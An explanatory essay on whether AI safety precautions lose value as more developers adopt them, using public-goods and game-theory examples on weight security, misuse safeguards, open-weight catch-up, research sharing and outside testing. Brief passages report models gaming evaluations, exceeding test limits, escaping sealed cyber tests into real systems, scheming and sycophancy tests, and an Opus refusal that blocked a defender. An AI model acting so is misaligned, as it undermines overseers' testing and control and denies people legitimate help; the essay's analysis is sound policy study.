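# Whether safety practices lose their value when every AI developer adopts them

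## How the value of a precaution can depend on who else takes it

Developers of advanced AI models take precautions against the harm their models could do. They test a model for dangerous abilities before release, train it to refuse some requests, guard it against theft, or hold it back until safeguards are ready. Most of these precautions are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework (a document setting out how a developer plans to manage risk as its models improve) in 2025. As these practices spread, it becomes important to know whether a precaution is worth as much when every developer takes it as when only one does. The answer varies a great deal between precautions.

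Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. If one developer spends heavily to protect its weights while a rival leaves weights of about the same quality poorly protected, a thief will go to the rival, and the public is hardly any safer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rewritten its policy partly on this reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company used to present protection against theft by states as its own commitment, but since February 2026 has listed it only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also ties the level of security needed to who else has joined a credible industry-wide safety regime. For the most capable models,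 security should hold against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but developers inside it need not guard against one another.

A public safety test, by contrast, can lose value as more developers pay attention to it. While few do, outsiders may learn a good deal about a model from its score. Once customers and regulators look at every model's score, every developer has a reason to prepare for the test, and a good score may reflect that preparation more than the model's safety. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They do not attribute this to wide adoption, so their finding shows that tests can lose value but not how much adoption contributes.

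### Three meanings of "loses its value"

The private value of a precaution is what it is worth to the developer that takes it. Its social value is how much it lowers the total risk to everyone. When k developers have adopted the precaution, its social value V(k) is the expected harm with no adopters minus the expected harm with k adopters. The marginal value of the latest adopter is V(k) − V(k − 1). As more developers adopt the precaution, its private value can fall while its social value rises.

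The next three tables use invented numbers for an industry of three developers. The social value they list for the precaution does not subtract its cost.

Suppose first that some customers pay more for a model from an unusually careful developer. That developer profits from its care until its rivals become careful too.

| Adopters | Private value to each adopter | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
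| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 |

By the third row, the practice gives its adopters no competitive advantage, but the public has three times the protection it had in the first. An executive who complains that the practice has lost its value is right about the value to adopters, shown in the middle column. The public has no reason to regret adoption on that account, though the lost advantage may well affect whether developers adopt the practice.

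A precaution can also add less value with each additional developer who takes it. For example, all three developers' models might share a flaw that each developer has an even chance of finding by searching independently, and whoever finds it tells the others. If k developers search, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − (1/2)^k.

| Developers searching | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Added by the latest searcher |
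|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 75% | 25 points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

The third search adds a quarter of what the first added, so the total still rises. If a search is expensive, the money for the third might do more good elsewhere, but that is an argument about cost that applies to any spending with diminishing returns.

The remaining possibility is that the practice itself becomes less effective as more developers adopt it. Suppose each developer has one faulty model that would do 10 units of harm if released, and a public test catches such faults less often as more developers prepare for it.

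| Adopters | Chance that the test catches a fault | Social value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | +9 |
| 2 | 60% | 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 20% | 6 | −6 |

With two adopters, the test works less well for each than it did for one alone, but together they prevent more harm. The total harm prevented falls only when a third developer adopts the test. Evidence that a practice has become less effective per use is therefore not enough to show that society should want less of it. Leaving cost aside, society has reason to want fewer adopters only when adding one reduces the total harm prevented, and even then it might do better to replace the test than to persuade a developer to drop it.

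Weight security fits none of these tables. Its social value might be 0 with one adopter, 0 with two, and 30 only once all three developers secure their weights. Adoption by everyone gives the precaution its value, even though a developer considering it alone would find the same discouraging value of zero as for a useless precaution.

### Public goods and how efforts combine

A lower risk of an AI disaster is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing towards it. This encourages free riding, or taking the benefit while others pay. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 4 and is worth 3 to each of three developers. If only one pays for it, the group receives 9 in benefits, but the developer that paid loses 1. If all three pay, each gains 5 overall. The weak form of the free-rider prediction is that voluntary groups will provide too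 little of a public good, and the strong form is that they will provide almost none.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds the same incentive among states, which benefit when other countries restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own development advantages. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats safety research as a public good that developers have trouble funding together, and proposes that government add to their contributions using a formula that favors projects with more contributors. Under the standard version of that formula, a project receives 9 in total if three developers give 1 each, but 3 if one developer gives 3.

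How bad the free riding gets depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared the sum with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits, as with a chain in which each person forges one link. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution does, as when many people try for a single prize that would benefit the whole community. The next table applies the rules to three developers whose efforts are 2, 5 and 8.

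| Rule | Result | If the lowest effort rises from 2 to 3 | If the highest effort rises from 8 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Hirshleifer showed that underprovision tends to be less severe under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and more severe under best shot. A developer that contributes the least in a weakest-link group cannot rely on the others to make up for it, because any cut it makes lowers the result for everyone, including itself. In a best-shot group, everyone except the leader can stop work and lose nothing. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing his or her duty.

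*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments with all three rules in which players moved in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that free riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. This is good evidence about how people behave under each rule in a laboratory, but it does not settle which rule governs a given AI precaution.

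Real precautions are rarely purely weakest-link or purely best-shot. Weight security is close to weakest-link only to the extent that a rival's model is a real substitute. If the easiest model to steal is a year out of date, better security for the newest one still protects a good deal. Economists also study intermediate "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions matter more than high ones but don't alone determine the outcome. The search for a shared flaw is close to best-shot because one success helps everyone, though a second searcher is still useful while nobody knows who will succeed.

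The weakest-link rule does not guarantee a good result either. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that a player's best reply in such a game is to match the lowest investment among the others. Anything above that is wasted. So a group is stable whether everyone invests heavily or everyone invests almost nothing. A developer's investment will depend on what it expects the least careful of the others to invest.

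### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two small games show precisely how those expectations matter. In both, developers A and B decide whether to adopt a precaution that costs its adopter 4. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

Suppose that efforts add up, and that each adopter's precaution is worth 3 to each developer.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
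| A adopts | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not adopt | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts the precaution, A gets 3 by not adopting it and 2 by adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A gets 0 by not adopting it and −1 by adopting it. A does better by not adopting it in either case, and the same is true for B. They therefore get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both adopted it.

The next case has the same cost and differs only in how the two developers' precautions combine. The precaution is worth 6 to each developer if both adopt it and nothing otherwise, which makes it a weakest-link good.

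| Assurance game | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| A does not adopt | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs when both adopt and when neither adopts are the same as before, but A now does best by making the same choice as B. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which no player can gain by changing course alone. In one, both adopt and get 2 each, and in the other, neither adopts and both get 0. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

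The assurance game therefore mainly needs trust and information, while the prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. Let p be the probability A assigns to B adopting. In the assurance game, A gains on average by adopting when 2p − 4(1 − p) is above 0, that is, when p is above two thirds. Credible information about B's conduct can raise p above that threshold without punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough, because A gains 1 by holding back even when certain that B will adopt, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of more than 1 for holding back would be enough, because adopting would then be better for each developer whatever the other did.

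Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this distinction to AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They say a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, and defects if it does not. A cooperating company can still compete hard on everything else. A common definition of a collective action problem requires that each party gain by defecting regardless of what others do. Askell and colleagues weakened this to "given what we expect others will do", so their definition includes assurance games where the parties expect each other to defect.

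From the same comparison of expected payoffs they drew five factors that favour cooperation:

- confidence that the other company will cooperate
- a high value on mutual cooperation
- a small loss from cooperating alone
- a small gain from exploiting the other's cooperation
- a low value on mutual defection

The factors can substitute for one another. In the assurance game above, if A could notice B's defection early and cut its loss from 4 to 1, the trust it needed would fall from two thirds to one third. Askell and colleagues also note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa. They add that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because promises of reciprocity and threats of retaliation change the payoff from defecting now.

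Askell and colleagues acknowledge how much their model simplifies. In practice, companies can invest in safety by degrees, can fall short without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. This last problem matters most in the assurance game, where the remedy depends on information. The model's payoffs also cover only the companies, and cooperation that suits companies can hurt everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a collective action problem for the sellers but mostly benefits their customers. The case for cooperation on safety is that the public also loses without it.

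Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice, and then argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that the dangers of superintelligent AI turn the race between states into a trust dilemma. The answer depends largely on how the players count the risk to themselves. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely receive payoffs of 2 each in a single round, against 1 each for two who develop safely, so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance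 of escaping disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent, mutual safety is better for both, although unsafe development remains tempting in every round.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, doubts in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that the prisoner's dilemma describes today's industry, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. That alone fits a prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting the other side's restraint always pays. The industry departs from the model only if those companies would also turn down a pause that bound everyone. Building trust would then not help, since they would prefer to race even if they were sure their rivals would pause, and only a change in their payoffs could persuade them to stop.

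## Safeguards against misuse and theft

The effectiveness of safeguards against outsiders depends heavily on how many developers adopt them, because outsiders choose their targets. Someone who wants dangerous help can send the same request to several models and use whichever one answers, and a thief can go after the worst-guarded model weights. The public's protection therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

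Safeguards against misuse also depend on preventing theft of a model's weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor for suspicious use and close accounts. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) points out that anyone who has the weights can remove most of these safeguards. If a model refuses reliably but its developer's security is poor, attackers can steal the weights more easily than they can get past the refusals.

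### When attackers can choose their model

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and 80% of attempts to get dangerous help from each model succeed. A new safeguard cuts this to 10%. In the middle column below, attackers know which models have the safeguard and can use any of the three. In the right-hand column, each attacker can use only one model, and attackers are split evenly among the three.

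| Developers with the safeguard | Success rate if attackers can choose | Success rate if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 2 | 80% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

If attackers can choose among the three developers, their success rate stays at 80% until the third developer adopts the safeguard, then falls by 70 points, as Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule implies. The gain still depends equally on all three, because any one of them could bring the rate back to 80% by dropping the safeguard.

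Every developer can use the same arithmetic as an excuse if none of the three has the safeguard. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds no danger, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, allows this reasoning. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. If they are, its own release probably adds little risk. This argument can be correct for any one release, but all three developers can make it at once, and then the success rate stays at 80% and no single developer seems responsible.

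### Why partial adoption usually helps

In practice, some attackers cannot choose which model they use. If half can choose and half can use only one model, the success rate falls from 80% to 68% with one adopter, 57% with two and 10% with three. The third adopter still lowers the rate most, but the first two now lower it by about 12 points each.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are among the easiest to misuse, but there are still obstacles to misusing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove these models' safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Hardware is another obstacle. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), people who use their own machines can usually run only small models, which are typically weaker than the best closed models.

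The skill barrier may not last long. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within days of its launch. Once someone publishes a version with weakened refusals, others can use it without knowing how to make one.

Differences in capability matter more. Suppose there are only two models, and a successful attack does 100 units of harm with the leading model and 40 with the older one. The safeguard again cuts the success rate from 80% to 10%, and attackers choose the model with the higher expected harm.

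| Who has the safeguard | Expected harm using the leading model | Expected harm using the older model | Harm after attackers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 32 | 80 |
| Only the older model's developer | 80 | 4 | 80 |
| Only the leading developer | 10 | 32 | 32 |
| Both | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The leading developer prevents 48 units of harm by adopting safeguards alone. The other developer prevents none alone, but prevents 22 units if the leader has already adopted them. So a developer with a clear lead has good reason to adopt safeguards without waiting, though that reason weakens as others catch up.

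The lead varies a lot by subject. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. In biology the gap has at times been very small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an August 2025 test in which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Other leading open-weight models did about as well.

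Safeguards in biology are also uneven. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the result is evidence of weaker refusals, not of a working route to a weapon. Still, one developer's safeguards do least for the public when other developers' models are nearly as capable but have weaker safeguards.

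Detection gives partial adoption another kind of value. An attacker can usually try more than once, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. If the developer permanently shuts out half of those whose attempts fail, the chance of ever succeeding with that model is only about 18%, however many times the attacker tries. A ban does not stop the same person from moving to a less careful developer, but a report to the police might. Suppose one developer in three has the safeguard, attackers cannot tell which, and each starts with a model picked at random. If the careful developer reports half of those whose attempts fail, and the police prevent them from trying again anywhere, then 15% of all attackers are stopped before they reach an unguarded model.

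### Google DeepMind's claim about social value

Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, has put the general point more directly than any other developer. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, refers to certain mitigations "whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Google's adoption of them would reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

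That passage does not name the mitigations, but the framework's recommendations make it fairly clear that Google mainly means the security of model weights. Google recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability, to be met by every developer whose model reaches it, and says these recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them. Google DeepMind had been more explicit in February 2025, when it called security a collective-action problem and applied the remark about social value to "any single actor's security mitigations".

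The levels come from a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Google recommends security slightly above level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Level 4 may include isolating the weights and strengthening the security of data centres. Google expects level 4 to slow innovation considerably and stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

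Developers have reason to take this view, because a company that pays for level 4 security alone may fall behind for little public benefit. But the claim is too strong if it includes developers with a real lead, whose weights are the most valuable to steal. Google's exceptions reflect this difference by treating higher security as having limited benefit when a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

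A further provision lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. If every developer used that test, security could stay low, because each developer could pass by matching the others.

### How long a closed model's safeguards matter

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor use, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. So once an open-weight model matches a closed one, attackers who can run the open model no longer have to get past the closed model's safeguards. The time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough measure of how long those safeguards protect the public.

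Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, listed in its *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2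 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

Newer estimates for GLM-5.3 fall in the same range. Kumari reported that CAISI put the model about four months behind the US frontier in September. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag using Epoch's index of cyber ability.

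| Estimate | Date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by Kumari | September 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows are about the same model, so much of the difference must come from the choice of tests. Some tests show no lag. In November 2026 the security firm A Security asked seven models to find flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched or beat all five closed ones. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. *How far behind are open models*, however, compared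 public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's general figure of four months, the lag would be nearer to eight.

Progress also comes in jumps, so an average lag is a poor forecast. AISI saw one of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, came close on at least one test. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that it produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

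Closed models have since advanced further. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and nobody was actively defending the network, so the result demonstrates ability but does not show that the models would defeat a competent security team. The safeguards on the newest models therefore protect against misuse of an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

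Attackers who can neither rent computing power nor get past a closed model's safeguards may have to wait longer than any of these lags, until models small enough for consumer hardware catch up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from August 2025, found that such models match the best AI within a year.

### What defenders can do with the delay

A safeguard that matters for only four to seven months can still be worth having, because defenders can use those months to make lasting repairs. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Kumari reported that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

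As a hypothetical example, suppose a new closed model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access to it repair 15 a month. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, attackers can still find 40 of those flaws, but if it takes seven months, all of them will have been repaired. The repairs last, so the closed model's safeguards have a lasting benefit even after attackers can use the open-weight model instead.

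The argument depends on repairs reaching the people who need them after a flaw is found. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who argues that attackers adapt much faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. If defenders in the example repaired only 5 flaws a month, a four-month lag would leave 80 of the 100 unrepaired.

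Delay helps less in biology, where defences take longer to build. Google draws the same distinction in its framework. It argues against very high security for models that help with cyberattacks, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. For models that help with weapons such as biological ones, it says stolen weights could be highly damaging, partly because defences are hard to build.

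Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, and the company turned instead to an open-weight model, which The Next Web identifies as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the episode supports openness, since a system that stops one attack can help stop many others.

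Refusing defenders does more harm as more developers adopt the safeguard. A defender refused by one model can turn to another only while some capable models lack the safeguard, and the same is true of an attacker. Developers can avoid much of this harm by making exceptions for people they have vetted, as Anthropic does in its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. In an emergency, these exceptions help only defenders who have already been vetted or can be vetted very quickly.

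### Why a common regime could lower the security each developer needs

So far, wider adoption has made each developer's safeguards more useful. The common regime in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would instead reduce the security each developer needs, since members would have to guard their weights only against outsiders. That reduction would start from a demanding standard. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate AI research make a strong case that even groups backed by leading states could not cause catastrophic harm by misusing or stealing them. Anthropic expects this to require security close to RAND's level 4.

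How much a regime would save a developer depends on who remains outside it. Suppose a developer would have to spend 10 a year to keep out criminals, 30 to keep out rival developers as well, and 100 to keep out a hostile state too.

| Who remains outside the regime | Annual cost of adequate security |
|---|---|
| Criminals, rival developers and the state | 100 |
| Criminals and the state | 100 |
| Criminals and rival developers | 30 |
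| Criminals only | 10 |

In this example, the developer needs just as much security if only its rivals join, because it still has to keep out the state, and security that stops the state also stops the rivals. It needs less when the strongest outsider joins. So an agreement among all developers would reduce the security each needs only if the most capable thieves were those developers, or states that the regime also binds and that would steal on their behalf. If a powerful state outside the regime wanted the weights, universal adoption by companies would change very little.

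Even if every company had good security, each would still need to guard against the others, since a rival that protects its own weights well may still try to steal someone else's. Companies could relax these defenses only under a credible regime that governs what its members do with dangerous models. It has to be credible because a member that cheated could steal the others' weights more easily once they had stopped guarding against it. Anthropic does not claim that such a regime exists.

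Some threats would be just as large even if every developer and every state joined the same agreement. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models prevent malicious employees with the highest levels of access, and even the chief executive, from using them to cause catastrophic harm. Google says that security also protects against a model copying its own weights out of the company.

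## Safety research, incident reports and outside testing

A better training method can protect every developer's models once its inventor publishes it, whereas good security protects one developer's weights. One company's use of the method doesn't make it less useful to another. The same is true of a warning about a flaw, or a report of an accident that could happen elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists information sharing and early-warning systems among developers' protective measures. The Forum is a non-profit industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

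### Why the value of another research team falls

Suppose three developers' models share a dangerous flaw, and each developer can fund a team with a 30% chance of finding a fix. The teams work independently and publish what they find.

| Teams | Chance that at least one finds the fix | Added by the latest team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 65.7% | 14.7 points |

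The third team is as good as the first, and it adds less only because there is a 51% chance that another team will find the fix anyway.

Free riding follows from the same numbers. Suppose the fix is worth 100 to each developer and a team costs 25. A developer that funds the only team gains 30 on average, which is more than the team costs. A second team would bring its funder only 21, so no developer funds one, even though it would be worth 63 to the three developers together and a third team would be worth 44. Even the first team may be slow to appear, because each developer would rather gain the 30 while another developer pays.

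The table treats the teams' chances of success as independent. If all three teams try the same idea, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30%, and adding more teams doesn't raise it. If they try three different ideas, of which at most one can work, the chance is 90%. Another team therefore helps most when it tries something new.

Repeating the same work can still be worthwhile as a check, especially when several developers are about to rely on a fix. Suppose half of all announced fixes work, and a replication succeeds for 90% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A successful replication then raises the chance that a fix works from 50% to 82%, and a failed one lowers it to 11%.

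### Publication and secrecy

If the developers keep their findings secret, none can free ride on another's research. Each has to fund its own team to have any chance of a fix, and each will, because the team costs 25 and the expected benefit is 30. The next table compares secrecy with publication.

| Arrangement | Teams | Chance that all three developers get the fix | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
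| Secrecy | 3 | 2.7% | 15 |
| Publication, with two developers free riding | 1 | 30% | 65 |
| Publication, with every developer funding a team | 3 | 65.7% | 122 |

Publishing safety research works better here than keeping it secret, even when two of the three developers contribute nothing. Under secrecy, a team that succeeds protects only its own developer's models, and the other teams have to repeat its work. Secrecy could work better if research were so expensive that nobody would pay for it without the prospect of an advantage over rivals, which is the usual argument for patents.

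Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that a significant share of alignment testing takes place within companies such as Anthropic and is published long afterwards or not at all. They thought this limited the exchange of ideas and allowed blind spots to develop.

Developers hold research back for two main reasons. One is that attackers can use a newly published jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, on every model that shares the weakness until the other developers repair it. The other reason is commercial. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks.

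The danger from attackers is a reason to tell other developers before the public, or sometimes to tell only them. In the example, sharing the fix privately with both rivals gives the same 65.7% as publishing it. However, private sharing leaves out developers outside the group, and independent researchers can't check the result. The commercial reason is harder to accommodate because it counts most strongly against telling rivals.

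### What developers share with one another

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, hacking and autonomous action by models

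Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve tests or safeguards. The agreement is therefore much narrower than open publication. A new method for training models to be honest would not fit easily into any of the three categories.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It didn't include the number of items or describe any particular repair, so outsiders can't tell how much duplicated work the agreement saves. The sharing is also limited to members, which don't include Z.ai and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models attackers could turn to. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

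Developers find it easier to share information about a common opponent. FDD (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced in April that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked efforts to copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A company that warns its rivals about copying efforts protects the whole group's commercial lead without having to reveal much about its own methods.

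Incident reports can help rivals too, because developers often make similar mistakes. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Anthropic's Claude models similarly got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A third developer that read either account would have good reason to check its own test environments.

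The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates this kind of voluntary exchange from formal reports to a government, which are usually required by law. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that a broad definition of an incident could produce so many reports that serious ones are hard to find. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. But the second problem is a real drawback of wide adoption, because an office that can investigate 50 reports a year may miss the important one among 500 unless it gets more staff or a good way to sort them.

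### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies switched off some of the filters around their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves, and they published the results together in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly by having a version of Claude invent situations and play the other parts in long simulated conversations. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company egregiously misaligned. The reasoning model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble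 with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

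The exchange worked partly as replication. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic also brought different approaches, testing for behaviour that OpenAI focused on less in its own tests, such as whistleblowing by a model. Bowman and colleagues argued that no single team could explore all the possible tests.

The results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. OpenAI built one of its tests from attacks that people had found against particular models, then replayed those attacks on Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3, but OpenAI pointed out that Claude might have weaknesses that those attacks did not expose. Anthropic could not use tests that need access to a model's private reasoning. All the models were already public, so the exchange could not affect the decision to release them.

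### When every developer wants the same testers

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed or played down. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

Any number of developers can use a published fix, but testers have limited time. Suppose one outside body has 24 weeks of testing time to divide equally among developers. Each developer's model has one serious flaw, and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding it. In the right-hand column, testers spend the first three weeks of every test arranging access and learning how the developer's systems work.

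| Developers tested | Weeks for each | Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws found on average | Flaws found if set-up takes three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8 | 57% | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 4 | 34% | 2.06 | 0.60 |

If tests need no set-up time, each developer gets a weaker test as more developers join, but the testers find more flaws in total. When set-up does take time, testing six developers uncovers about half as many flaws as testing three, so society would do better with fewer, longer tests, and better still with more testers or a quicker set-up. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI said more standard tools would make future rounds easier, and it has since published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

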